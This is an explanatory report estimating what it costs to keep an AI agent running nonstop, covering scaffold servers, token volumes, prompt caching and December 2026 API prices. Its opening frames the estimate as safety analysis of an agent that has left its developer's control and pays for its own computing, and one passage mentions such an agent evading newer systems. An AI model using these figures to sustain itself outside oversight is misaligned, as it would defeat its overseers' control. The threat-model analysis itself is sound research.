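# What it costs to keep a capable AI agent running continuously

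## What has to be paid for to keep an AI agent running?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model tools, a memory and its next input, so that it can work through many steps without a person prompting each one. Keeping an agent running means paying for the computers that run both the model and the program. Nearly all of the money goes to the model. The rest pays for a small server, some storage and a network connection, which together cost about as much as hosting a modest website.

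The question arises in AI safety because an agent outside its developer's control still needs money for computing. It could earn that money itself or get it from a backer, meaning a willing person or organisation. Either way, the size of the bill affects how long the agent could last.

### Model and scaffold

Engineers call the program around the model a scaffold, or harness. The scaffold gives the model tools and manages the loop, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Teaching material from the University of Virginia compares the scaffold to "hands and eyes" because it gives the model, which supplies the intelligence, an environment to work in.

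In each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the model text containing its instructions, a list of the available tools and the record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with more text, which often includes a request, such as to run a command or open a file. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's only continuity is in the record and files that the scaffold keeps. When the record grows too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold either summarises it or starts a fresh session from a handoff note. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used both methods in coding agents that work for hours.

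None of this takes much computing. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that an evening's work, a short command script and one file of structured notes are enough to build a working long-running agent. Railway, a hosting company, estimates in *Estimate the Cost of Running AI Agents* that a typical always-on scaffold uses 300 MB of memory and a twentieth of a processor core on average, which costs about $4 a month at its rates.

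The scaffold's design nevertheless has a large effect on the bill, because it determines how often the agent calls the model. An Anthropic engineer gave the same one-sentence request, for a program that makes retro video games, to a single agent and to a scaffold that split the work between a planner, a builder and a tester. The scaffold cost more than 20 times as much, but it produced a game the engineer could play, while in the single agent's version the characters did not respond to the controls. The engineer later used a newer model and a simpler scaffold to build a music production program in about four hours for $124 in model charges, or about $31 an hour. By comparison, a server that could run the scaffold costs about one cent an hour to rent from Hetzner, a German hosting company.

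### Why the model takes the money

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. They quote prices per million tokens and charge more for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads. Agents use input tokens very quickly because every step resends the accumulated record.

Railway gives an example priced at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A run takes ten calls. The record grows from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens and averages 11,000, so the model reads 110,000 tokens in all, for 33 cents. It writes 500 tokens per call, which adds 7.5 cents. At about 40 cents per run, 500 runs a day cost about $6,000 a month. Railway puts the hosting of a complete agent, including a database and file storage, at $10 to $30 a month.

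The example somewhat overstates the model's share of the cost because it charges every input token at the full rate. Most of what an agent sends is text the model has already processed, and many providers store the results of that processing and bill the repeated text at a steep discount. An agent's token bill therefore has three main parts: fresh input, cached input, and output. Errors, however, raise the model's cost, because the tokens are billed again when a failed run restarts. Railway estimates that a 10% failure rate with three retries adds roughly 30% to the token bill. Neither correction brings the model's cost close to the server's.

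### Three ways to pay for the model

The simplest arrangement is to pay by the token through an API, a connection over which the scaffold sends text to a model on the provider's machines. The backer owns no hardware and pays nothing while the agent is idle. But the provider can close the account, and the strongest models are usually available only through an API because their developers do not release them for others to run.

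Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its parameters, or weights, the numbers set by training. Suitable hardware generally means GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and the main constraint is usually the GPU's own memory. To write each token, the GPU has to read the parameters in use, and it can do that quickly only if they are in that memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 GB. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre GPU, holds 141 GB, so the model needs eight of them, which leaves a little room for the text in progress.

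A backer can rent such a machine by the hour. DigitalOcean's *Droplet Pricing*, which the American hosting company last verified on 17 November 2026, lists one H200 at $4.47 an hour and eight at $35.76. DigitalOcean keeps charging when the agent is idle, and even when the GPU machine is off, until the customer deletes the machine. Utilisation, the share of the machine's possible output that gets used, therefore matters. An API provider keeps its GPUs busy by serving many customers at once, whereas a single agent may leave most of a rented machine's capacity idle.

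Buying the hardware replaces the hourly charge with one large payment, followed by electricity and repairs. Utilisation matters as much as it does when renting, because an idle machine costs the same to buy as a busy one. Ownership does remove the monthly rental bill, which a backer might fail to pay.

Storing a model is much cheaper than running it. In a worked example from Cloudflare's *Pricing* for its file storage service, 1,000 GB costs $14.85 a month. That is enough space for the trillion-parameter model just described. The same $14.85 would pay for 25 minutes of running it on DigitalOcean's eight H200s.

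### What counts as capable, and which price to follow

Costs vary enormously with the model, so any estimate depends on what "capable" means. Here it means able to complete, unaided, software tasks that take skilled people several hours. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and calculates the task length at which a given agent would succeed half the time. It calls this the agent's 50% time horizon. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep running; agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

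Cotra, a METR researcher, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. The second figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Both models meet the definition, and newer models can do much longer tasks. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Citing press coverage of that update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the achievable length doubles roughly every 3.6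 months.

An agent can run for a month without having a month-long time horizon, because a scaffold can hand it one job after another indefinitely. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It is much less certain that the agent would also manage its own affairs well over that month, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

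A backer who wants a capable agent can either keep it at a fixed level of capability or keep upgrading to the newest model, and the costs of these two policies change differently over time. Under the first, the backer picks a level, such as that of Opus 4.5, and keeps buying whichever model reaches it most cheaply. The price of a fixed level tends to fall as rival developers and open-weight models catch up and as chips and software become more efficient. Under the second, the backer pays whatever the leading developers charge for their best model at the time. Competition may lower that price too, but a developer with a clearly better model has little reason to cut it, and an agent that can take on longer jobs may well use more tokens.

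Reports of a rapid fall in "the price of AI" usually refer to the price of a fixed level of capability. If the length of the tasks that the newest agents can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year. An agent kept at last year's level would then do its old work as well as before, but could handle tasks only a tenth as long as the newest agent could. The fixed-level price is the relevant one for an agent that only has to keep doing a known job. The price of the newest model probably matters more if the agent has to compete with newer systems or evade them.

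### The floor cost

Running an agent has a floor cost that does not fall with model prices. It covers a server for the scaffold, storage, network traffic and, if the agent needs a stable public address, a domain name. This cost applies most clearly when the model is billed by the token. If the model runs on a rented GPU machine or a home computer, the scaffold can run on the same machine and doesn't need a separate server.

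Hetzner's cheapest cloud server, the CX23, has cost $6.49 a month before tax since June 2026. Its 4 GB of memory and 40 GB disk are enough for an agent that runs a web browser or tests software. DigitalOcean's *Simple, predictable pricing for virtual machines* lists a $4 monthly plan with 512 MiB of memory, just enough for the scaffold in Railway's example, and a $24 plan with 4 GiB. These prices are fairly typical. Suominen (2026), in *Cloud Pricing Comparison (2026-08)*, compared small plans at eight hosts and found that the cheapest at each, including storage and a public internet address, cost between €1.55 and €11.95 a month, though the €1.55 plan requires a twelve-month commitment.

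Text takes up very little space. An agent that reads and writes 8 million new tokens a day, a heavy load, produces about 1 GB of logs a month at four bytes per token. Cloudflare stores the first 10 GB free and charges 1.5 cents a month for each additional GB. DigitalOcean charges a flat $5 a month for 250 GiB, according to its *Spaces Pricing*.

Traffic also costs almost nothing, even though the scaffold resends the same record repeatedly. If it sends the model 256 million tokens a day, nearly all of them repeated, it sends about 31 GB of data a month. DigitalOcean's $4 server includes 500 GiB, and Hetzner includes at least 20 TB in its European locations and charges $1.20 for each additional terabyte.

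Verisign, which operates the .com registry, raised its annual wholesale fee for a domain from $10.26 to $10.97 on 1 November 2026 (Verisign, 2026). *What the .com price increase in 2026 means for your domain portfolio* (Piti, 2026) gives a cost of $11.18 a year including the other charges that a registrar passes on, which works out to 93 cents a month.

The table adds these items up for three set-ups, in US dollars a month before tax.

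| Item | Minimal | Ordinary | Roomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 4.00 (DigitalOcean, 512 MiB) | 6.49 (Hetzner, 4 GB) | 24.00 (DigitalOcean, 4 GiB) |
| Public IPv4 address | included | 0.60 (Hetzner) | included |
| Extra storage | 0.00 (Cloudflare, 10 GB) | 1.35 (Cloudflare, 100 GB) | 5.00 (DigitalOcean, 250 GiB) |
| Outgoing traffic | included | included | included |
| .com domain | none | 0.93 | 0.93 |
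| **Total per month** | **4.00** | **9.37** | **29.93** |
| **Total per year** | **48** | **112** | **359** |

About $10 a month is a reasonable working figure, and it sits at the bottom of Railway's range for a complete agent.

This part of the bill has been rising. In April 2026 Hetzner raised its cloud server prices in Germany and Finland by 30 to 37%, blaming "drastic price increases in various areas in the IT sector" (Webhosting.today, 2026). In June it raised the price of the CX23 by a further 38%, from €3.99 to €5.49, and more than doubled the price of a mid-range plan, the CPX22. The June increase covered new orders and changes of server size, so a backer who already had a server and kept it the same size still paid the old price. Domain prices are rising more slowly. In its customer guide *Why Did .com Prices Go Up and How High Will They Go?*, the registrar Porkbun anticipates increases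 of about 7% a year until 2030, which would still leave a .com under $15 a year.

For an agent with Railway's $6,000 token bill, the $10 minimum for a server is less than 0.2% of the total. The server matters more for an agent that wakes a few times an hour and uses a cheap model, where it could cost as much as the tokens.

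## How many tokens does an agent use in a month?

On this report's assumptions, an agent that works without pause uses nearly 8 billion tokens a month. About 97% are cached input, which is text the model rereads. The model writes less than 1% of the total.

### One turn of the loop

A turn is one call to the model, together with any tool calls that result from it. For example, an agent partway through repairing a program might have a context, the record that the scaffold sends with every call, that includes 62,500 tokens the model has already read. The scaffold appends 1,500 new tokens and sends all 64,000. The model writes 500 tokens, mostly reasoning and a command to run the program's tests, and the tests return 1,000 tokens. On the next turn, those 500 and 1,000 tokens are new, and the other 64,000 are old.

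The context therefore grows by 1,500 tokens a turn, and the model rereads each token on every later turn until the scaffold shortens the record. If the context starts at c tokens and grows by g tokens a turn, the model rereads about cn + gn²/2 tokens over n turns. In a long session the second term is much larger than the first, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the rereading.

Scaffolds stop this growth by compaction, summarising the earlier turns in a separate model call. According to *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of context compression, the agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor compacts when the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once) is full, while GitHub's command-line agent compacts when it is 80% full. Suppose an agent begins each stretch of work with 12,500 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and summary, and compacts when it reaches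 112,500. Its context then averages 62,500 tokens, and it compacts every 67 turns. Over those turns the model reads 100,000 new tokens and rereads about 4.2 million.

Rereading costs much less than a first reading because the provider does not repeat the work. When a model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the key-value cache stores. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to find what is relevant, then combines the matching values. Each key and value depends only on the text up to that point, so the provider can reuse them when the scaffold resends the same text with something added at the end. *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) calls this reuse between calls prefix caching. *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis,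 explains that the cached share of the input approaches 100% as a session gets longer, because each addition is small compared with the text before it.

The cache takes up far more space than the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the small model Kim and colleagues used by default, it needs 128 KB per token. A 62,500-token context needs about 8 GB of cache, although its text would fit in 250 KB. Providers therefore delete unused entries, often within minutes. A change near the start of the context, such as a new clock time in the instructions, also makes the stored results for everything after it unusable.

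### The two reference workloads

The nonstop workload is 4,000 such turns a day, or one every 21.6 seconds. The light workload is a fiftieth of that, or 80 turns a day. A month here means 30 days.

| | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 1,500 | 62,500 | 500 | 64,500 |
| **Nonstop**, per day | 6 million | 250 million | 2 million | 258 million |
| Nonstop, per month | 180 million | 7.5 billion | 60 million | 7.74 billion |
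| Nonstop, per year | 2.19 billion | 91.25 billion | 730 million | 94.17 billion |
| **Light**, per day | 120,000 | 5 million | 40,000 | 5.16 million |
| Light, per month | 3.6 million | 150 million | 1.2 million | 155 million |
| Light, per year | 43.8 million | 1.83 billion | 14.6 million | 1.88 billion |

Two million output tokens a day is an average of about 23 tokens, or 17 English words, a second. The model writes faster than that but pauses while its tools run.

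The light workload would suit an agent that wakes three or four times an hour to check on something, but its figure for cached tokens depends on how the agent spaces its turns. If the agent wakes every 18 minutes for a single turn, the provider will probably have deleted the cache by then, and the 5 million cached tokens become fresh input, nearly as much as the nonstop agent uses. The agent can avoid most of this extra fresh input by taking its turns in bursts, starting each time from a short note instead of the full record, or paying for longer cache storage where the provider sells it.

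### How the assumptions compare with recorded agents

Coding agents are the best-documented kind of agent because they log the tokens and timing of every call. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected eight months of logs from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The logs cover 4,265 sessions and 357,161 turns.

The average turn produced 523 output tokens, close to the assumed 500. It also used about 6,550 fresh tokens, more than four times the assumed 1,500, but most of these were old text that the provider had deleted from its cache, usually while the developer was reading, thinking or away. Without those cache misses, the average falls to between 1,400 and 1,700. A nonstop agent has no developer to wait for, so the fairest comparison is with turns that followed a tool result. In those turns, 97.5% of the input came from the cache, close to the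 97.7% assumed for the nonstop workload.

The assumed pace is somewhat faster than the pace in the logs, where the model took an average of 11.5 seconds per turn and the tools another 16.8. At that rate, an agent would take about 3,050 turns a day. Tool calls of more than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time, so an agent that seldom runs long jobs could take well over 4,000 turns a day.

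The context differed more, averaging about 147,000 cached tokens per turn, more than twice the assumed figure. An agent working around the clock at the pace and context length that Zhu and colleagues recorded would use about 470 million tokens a day, or 1.8 times the nonstop workload.

Context lengths vary widely across other records. Some of the shortest come from AA-AgentPerf, a hardware test that replays recorded agent sessions to measure how many agents a machine can serve. In those sessions, agents built on open-weight models worked on issues in public code repositories. According to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the sessions have up to 200 turns, and each call has between 5,000 and 131,000 input tokens, with an average of about 27,000.

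AgentX, a similar test from SemiAnalysis, replays Claude Code sessions, which are much heavier. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* describes a collection of 8,271 sessions with 3.41 million calls and 613 billion tokens, or about 180,000 tokens a call, with 99% of the input cached. The test uses 393 of these sessions, each with at least 20 calls and no more than ten subagents at once. The median call in those 393 sessions had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. Leaving out short sessions raises the figures because context builds up over time, but the full collection also has long contexts.

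The largest record comes from GitHub Copilot. Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a week of its traffic from June 2026, covering 3.2 million users and 761 million model calls. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026), a summary of their paper, reports that the median call had 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens. The average input was about 125,000 tokens because a minority of calls had very long contexts.

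Two smaller records have the longest contexts. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) examines one company's use of Claude Code, where each call had about 480,000 input tokens. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of agent scaffolds, also reports the tokens used to prepare the paper itself. Over eight days, two Claude Code sessions took 3,610 turns and read 1.61 billion tokens from the cache, or about 200 million a day. They also wrote 6 million new tokens a day to the cache. The sessions nearly matched both daily figures for the nonstop workload with only about 450 turns a day, because their average context was about seven times as long.

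The table uses the average input from each record and is calculated for an agent that takes 4,000 turns a day. The output figure for GitHub Copilot is a median.

| Record | Input per turn | Output per turn | Cached share of input | Input at 4,000 turns a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, open-weight agents | 27,000 | often a few hundred | – | 108 million |
| **Nonstop workload** | **64,000** | **500** | **97.7%** | **256 million** |
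| *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, GitHub Copilot | 125,000 | 247 | 92–94% from a request's third call | 500 million |
| Zhu and colleagues, 43 developers | 154,000 | 523 | 95.7% | 615 million |
| SemiAnalysis, full collection | 180,000 | – | 99% | 720 million |
| *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* | 460,000 | 1,050 | 97.1% | 1.84 billion |
| *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* | 480,000 | 630 | 99.3% | 1.92 billion |

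The nonstop workload is therefore modest for an agent with a very large context window and a backer who does not watch the bill. It is more realistic for an agent whose scaffold compacts its context early to save money. All of these records come from programming, and an agent that mostly answers messages or follows the news might use tokens quite differently.

The cached share is less certain than the table suggests, because it is lower in traffic from many kinds of agents. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to dozens of model providers, sorts its customers' accounts each month into agentic, human and mixed, based on how often they call tools, how many turns their conversations have and how quickly their requests follow one another. In September 2026, just under 90% of agentic tokens were cached input and around 1% were output, according to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026).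 In January, the cached share was closer to 60%. If the nonstop agent had the mix in OpenRouter's worked example (87% cached, 12% fresh, 1% output), it would use about 31 million fresh tokens a day instead of 6 million.

OpenRouter's average includes short jobs and agents that pause long enough to lose their cache, so it probably understates the share of input that a single uninterrupted agent can read from cache. Short jobs lower the share even when no person is involved, because every new run has to read its instructions and files from the beginning. *TokTier* (2026), a study of how serving systems convert text into tokens, cites a public record of 610 autonomous runs on software problems. Those runs averaged only 33 calls each, and 94.2% of their input was cached.

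Agentic accounts generated 76% of the 790 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter in October, or about 600 trillion (EconoTimes, *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume*, 2026). About 75,000 agents on the nonstop workload would use that many in a month.

### Tokens per task and per working day

Agents can also be compared by how many tokens they use to finish a task. The most detailed measurements come from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues), which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab posted in April 2026. The study tested eight models from 2025 on the same 500 software problems, each a real issue from a public code repository with tests to check the repair. Every model attempted every problem four times, for 16,000 runs in all. The agents worked without human help in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold that sent the full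 history back to the model on every turn.

The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single question that required reasoning. Input caused most of the difference. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues divided each run into five phases, from setting up to final checks. Cached input was the largest category in every phase, in both tokens and dollars. Rereading it added a steady, slowly rising amount to the cost of each turn. The cost jumped when the agent read or wrote something long, such as a newly opened file or a test script.

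Averaged over all models and runs, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, so the nonstop workload would cover at most 37 problems a day if they were all as large as the largest. When one model attempted the same problem four times, its largest run typically used twice as many tokens as its smallest, and in extreme cases runs of the same problem differed by a factor of 30. Runs that used more tokens involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files but were not noticeably more successful.

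Neither people nor the models could forecast these amounts well. Of the problems that experts expected to take a person under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' advance estimates of their own usage were usually too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the actual amounts. A backer therefore cannot predict the cost of the next task well. The monthly total should be steadier, because differences between tasks average out over hundreds of them, as long as the model and scaffold stay the same.

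Estimates of the tokens needed for a human working day are much rougher. SemiAnalysis published examples of its analysts' tasks, with the token spending on each and the labour it replaced. From these, one online commenter estimated that eight hours of human work would cost $7 to $30 in tokens, or 7 to 30 million tokens at the firm's average price of about $1 per million. The commenter was replying to a writer who had estimated 40 million to 1.3 billion. SemiAnalysis chose which examples to publish, so they may leave out failures.

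The nonstop agent uses 86 million tokens in eight hours, three to twelve times the commenter's estimate. Part of the gap arises because agents often finish tasks several times faster than people, and a nonstop agent moves straight on to the next one. The rest may be waste, or the agent may be doing harder work than routine analysis.

### What changes the total by a factor of ten

Context length has the greatest effect on an agent that is always busy. The longest average context in the table is 18 times the shortest. Tool descriptions also matter because the scaffold sends them every turn. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* gives the example of 93 tools whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens. At 4,000 turns a day, they add about 220 million tokens a day, which nearly doubles the nonstop workload.

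Compacting earlier reduces token use. If the agent compacts at 32,500 tokens instead of 112,500, its average context falls to 22,500 tokens and its daily total to about 98 million, plus about 10 million for the extra summarising calls. But summaries lose detail, so the agent may have to reread files. Compaction also disrupts the cache, because the summary is new text. In the Copilot data, compaction removed a median of 73% of the context, but the cached share of the next call's input fell by a median of 66%.

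The more time an agent spends idle, the fewer tokens it uses in a month. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, waiting for a person took up 92% of the elapsed time. An agent that has to wait for approvals, replies or slow computations might take a tenth as many turns as in the nonstop workload. Waits that outlast the cache reduce the saving, because the agent then has to process old tokens again. After more than ten idle minutes, Copilot's cache supplied only 0 to 5% of the next call's input. Reprocessing 62,500 old tokens in one turn uses as much fresh input as 42 ordinary turns.

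Subagents are extra copies of the loop, each with its own context, that the main agent starts for part of a job. Ten of them working all day would use about ten times as many tokens as one. Most current use is much lighter. Although 44% of the AgentX sessions included subagents, half of the subagent groups finished within 2.3 minutes, according to SemiAnalysis. Copilot had a median of only 1.15 model calls running at once. Subagents can also save tokens, because they start with short contexts and return only their conclusions to the main agent.

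Retries multiply the cost of individual jobs. In the Copilot data, 9% of users' requests involved a failed tool call, and those requests took a median of 36 model calls, four times as many as usual. If the failures caused that whole difference, they would raise the total number of calls by 27%, close to the 30% in Railway's example. For an agent that runs nonstop, though, retries mostly take up turns it would have spent on other work, so it gets less done but uses about the same number of tokens per day.

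Browser use mainly adds fresh input. Suppose each turn returns a 15,000-token web page instead of 1,000 tokens from a test run. Fresh input rises tenfold, to 62 million tokens a day, and the context fills up after six or seven turns instead of 67. Total token use rises by only about half, including the additional summaries, because compaction still limits the length of the context. But the agent would have to summarise its record every two or three minutes. A scaffold can avoid much of this by passing on only the relevant part of each page, or by removing pages from the record once the agent has used them.

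## What does a continuous agent cost through a paid API?

At December 2026 prices, the nonstop workload costs $5,000 to $7,000 a month on the strongest closed models and about $100 on V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Much of the gap between the models comes from the price of cached input, which many price comparisons leave out. The light workload costs a fiftieth as much as the nonstop one.

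### The formula

With tokens in millions a day and prices in dollars per million tokens:

monthly cost = 30 × (fresh × its price + cached × its price + output × its price)

Take a model that costs $5 for fresh input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. Anthropic charged these prices for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, according to the VentureBeat journalist Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. The nonstop workload then costs $205 a day:

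| | Million tokens a day | Price per million | Cost a day | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 6 | $5.00 | $30 | 15% |
| Cached input | 250 | $0.50 | $125 | 61% |
| Output | 2 | $25.00 | $50 | 24% |
| **Total** | **258** | | **$205** | |

Thirty days cost $6,150 and a year costs $74,825. The light workload costs $4.10 a day, which comes to $123 a month and just under $1,500 a year.

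Cached input is the largest cost, even though each cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one. The nonstop agent uses 7.5 billion cached tokens a month, so raising the cached price by 10 cents per million tokens adds $750 to the monthly bill. The same increase adds $18 if applied to fresh input and $6 if applied to output.

### The bill at December 2026 prices

The table applies the formula to six models, in US dollars before tax.

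| Model | Fresh / cached / output, per million | Nonstop, per month | Nonstop, per year | Light, per month | Light, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 / 0.40 / 40.00 | 6,840 | 83,220 | 137 | 1,664 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 / 0.20 / 40.00 | 5,340 | 64,970 | 107 | 1,299 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.00 / 0.30 / 15.00 | 3,690 | 44,895 | 74 | 898 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 / 0.10 / 10.00 | 1,710 | 20,805 | 34 | 416 |
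| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 / 0.01 / 0.50 | 123 | 1,497 | 2.46 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0.15 / 0.003 / 0.60 off-peak | 103 | 1,257 | 2.07 | 25 |

The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's November prices for Astra and Sol come from *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* by the programmer Willison (2026), except for Sol's cached price, which comes from the comparison page *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The price of Luna, a small model, comes from OpenAI's own list. Franzen gives the September prices for DeepSeek's model and for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The K3 row is only a rough guide for K3.1 Pro, a newer model that Moonshot also sells.

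DeepSeek doubles its prices at peak times, which Franzen lists as 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday. The table's costs are for an agent that works at its usual pace through these 35 hours, which are 21% of the week. An agent that paused at peak times would do 21% less work and cost about $68 a month instead of $103.

The cheapest row, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, matters most for a backer with little money, provided the model is capable enough. In DeepSeek's own benchmarks, it beat Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.5, a model that could already handle tasks of about five hours. Franzen reports that early outside evidence gave more support to the claim that V4.1-Flash performs well for its price than to the claim that it is clearly ahead in ability. It therefore probably meets the definition of capable used here, but benchmark scores are weaker evidence than a measured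 time horizon. On the light workload, its tokens cost about $2 a month, less than the server that runs the scaffold.

The table compares the cost of the same tokens, but models need different numbers of tokens to do the same work. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra outscored GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. Lower prices cannot explain all of that saving. OpenAI cut the fresh input and output prices by 20% and the cached input price by 60%, so even an agent that used only cached input would pay 40% of the old cost for the same tokens. The newer model must also have used fewer tokens, which fits OpenAI's statement in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both new models write less on demanding tasks.

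A backer can also change token use by adjusting the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Willison tested several effort settings by asking GPT-6.2 Astra to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at "high" and 88.71 cents at "max", nearly eight times as much.

### What the cache discount is worth

Without a cache discount, the nonstop agent would pay the full input price for all 256 million tokens it sends each day. At the prices in the worked example, the bill would rise from $6,150 a month to $39,900. The increase is larger for models with a steeper discount:

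| Model | With cache discount, per month | Without, per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $6,840 | $63,840 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $5,340 | $63,840 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | $3,690 | $23,940 | 6 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1,710 | $15,960 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | $103 | $1,436 | 14 |

One misplaced line in the instructions could make a scaffold keep invalidating its prompt cache, so that the backer pays ten times as much as necessary.

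Cache pricing also explains why two models with the same advertised price can have different bills. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 for input and $40 for output, but the nonstop workload costs $1,500 a month less on Fable because its cached price is half as high. GPT-6 Luna's fresh input and output prices are lower than DeepSeek's, but its cached price is more than three times as high, so this workload costs more on Luna. For the same reason, a cut in advertised prices may not match the change in the bill. OpenAI cut advertised prices by 20% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the bill for the nonstop workload fell by 44%, from $12,300 to $6,840.

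DeepSeek (2026) makes the same point in its launch announcement for V4.1-Flash, saying that charges for cached input "often account for a large share of agent costs". It redesigned the model partly to reduce these charges. The new key-value cache uses a quarter of the GPU memory and an eighth of the disk space that the previous generation's did.

Because V4.1-Flash is open-weight, many other companies host it, and their cache prices vary widely. Merge's comparison page, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, lists DeepInfra at $0.14 for fresh input, $0.0042 for cached input and $0.42 for output, after a 30% promotional discount. Baseten charges $0.30, $0.03 and $1.20. The nonstop workload would cost $82 a month at DeepInfra and $351 at Baseten.

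The host with the lowest advertised input price can be a poor choice for an agent. In October 2026, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) ranked the host Relace first on input price, at 1.8 cents per million fresh tokens, about an eighth of DeepSeek's off-peak price. But Relace charged 1 cent per million tokens for cached input and $1 for output, so the nonstop workload would cost $138 a month, a third more than at DeepSeek. Relace was also too slow for that workload. At the listed speed of 23 tokens a second, writing the 500 tokens of one turn takes about 22 seconds, slightly longer than the agent has for the whole turn, including running its tools.

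Prices from resellers can also change within days. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) records six changes to V4.1-Flash's price on OpenRouter between 17 and 26 November. Fresh input cost 3 cents per million tokens on 24 November and 15 cents two days later. A backer who wants a predictable bill would do better to buy from the developer or from a host with a fixed price.

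### Charges outside the formula

Some providers charge extra to put text into the cache. On Anthropic's September 2026 rate card, storing a token costs 1.25 times the fresh price for five minutes and twice the fresh price for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. The nonstop agent rereads nearly everything it sends, so the 25% surcharge applies to almost all of its fresh input. That adds $225 a month to the worked example. If the newest models keep the same ratios, it adds $360 for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra and $90 for GPT-6.2 Sol, or 5 to 7% of the bill.

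Longer cache storage is well worth its price for an agent that runs the light workload as a single turn every 18 minutes. With a five-minute cache, which would expire between turns, the agent would cost $798 a month at the worked example's prices instead of $123. With one-hour storage, it would cost $141. OpenAI's 30-minute cache would also last from one turn to the next.

Some API providers charge more per token for long contexts. Xiaomi, for example, doubles the price of its MiMo-V2.5 Pro model when the input exceeds 256,000 tokens. The nonstop agent avoids such surcharges because its scaffold compacts the context at 112,500 tokens.

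Providers charge separately for tools that run on their machines. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches, plus the tokens in the results. If a tenth of the nonstop agent's turns included a search, the searches would cost $120 a month, about as much as all the agent's tokens would cost on GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI also rents containers, small isolated computers in which a model can run commands. A container with 4 GB of memory costs 12 cents per 20 minutes, or $259 a month if it runs continuously, while a 4 GB server from Hetzner that does the same job costs $6.49 a month.

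### Flat-rate subscriptions

AI companies also sell monthly subscriptions, which often include their strongest models. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans for individuals and on its Team and Enterprise plans. According to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing services, ChatGPT Pro cost $100 or $200 a month in October 2026 and included GPT-6 Astra up to a weekly or monthly message cap. Moonshot's memberships cost $19 to $199 a month when paid monthly, according to Kimi.

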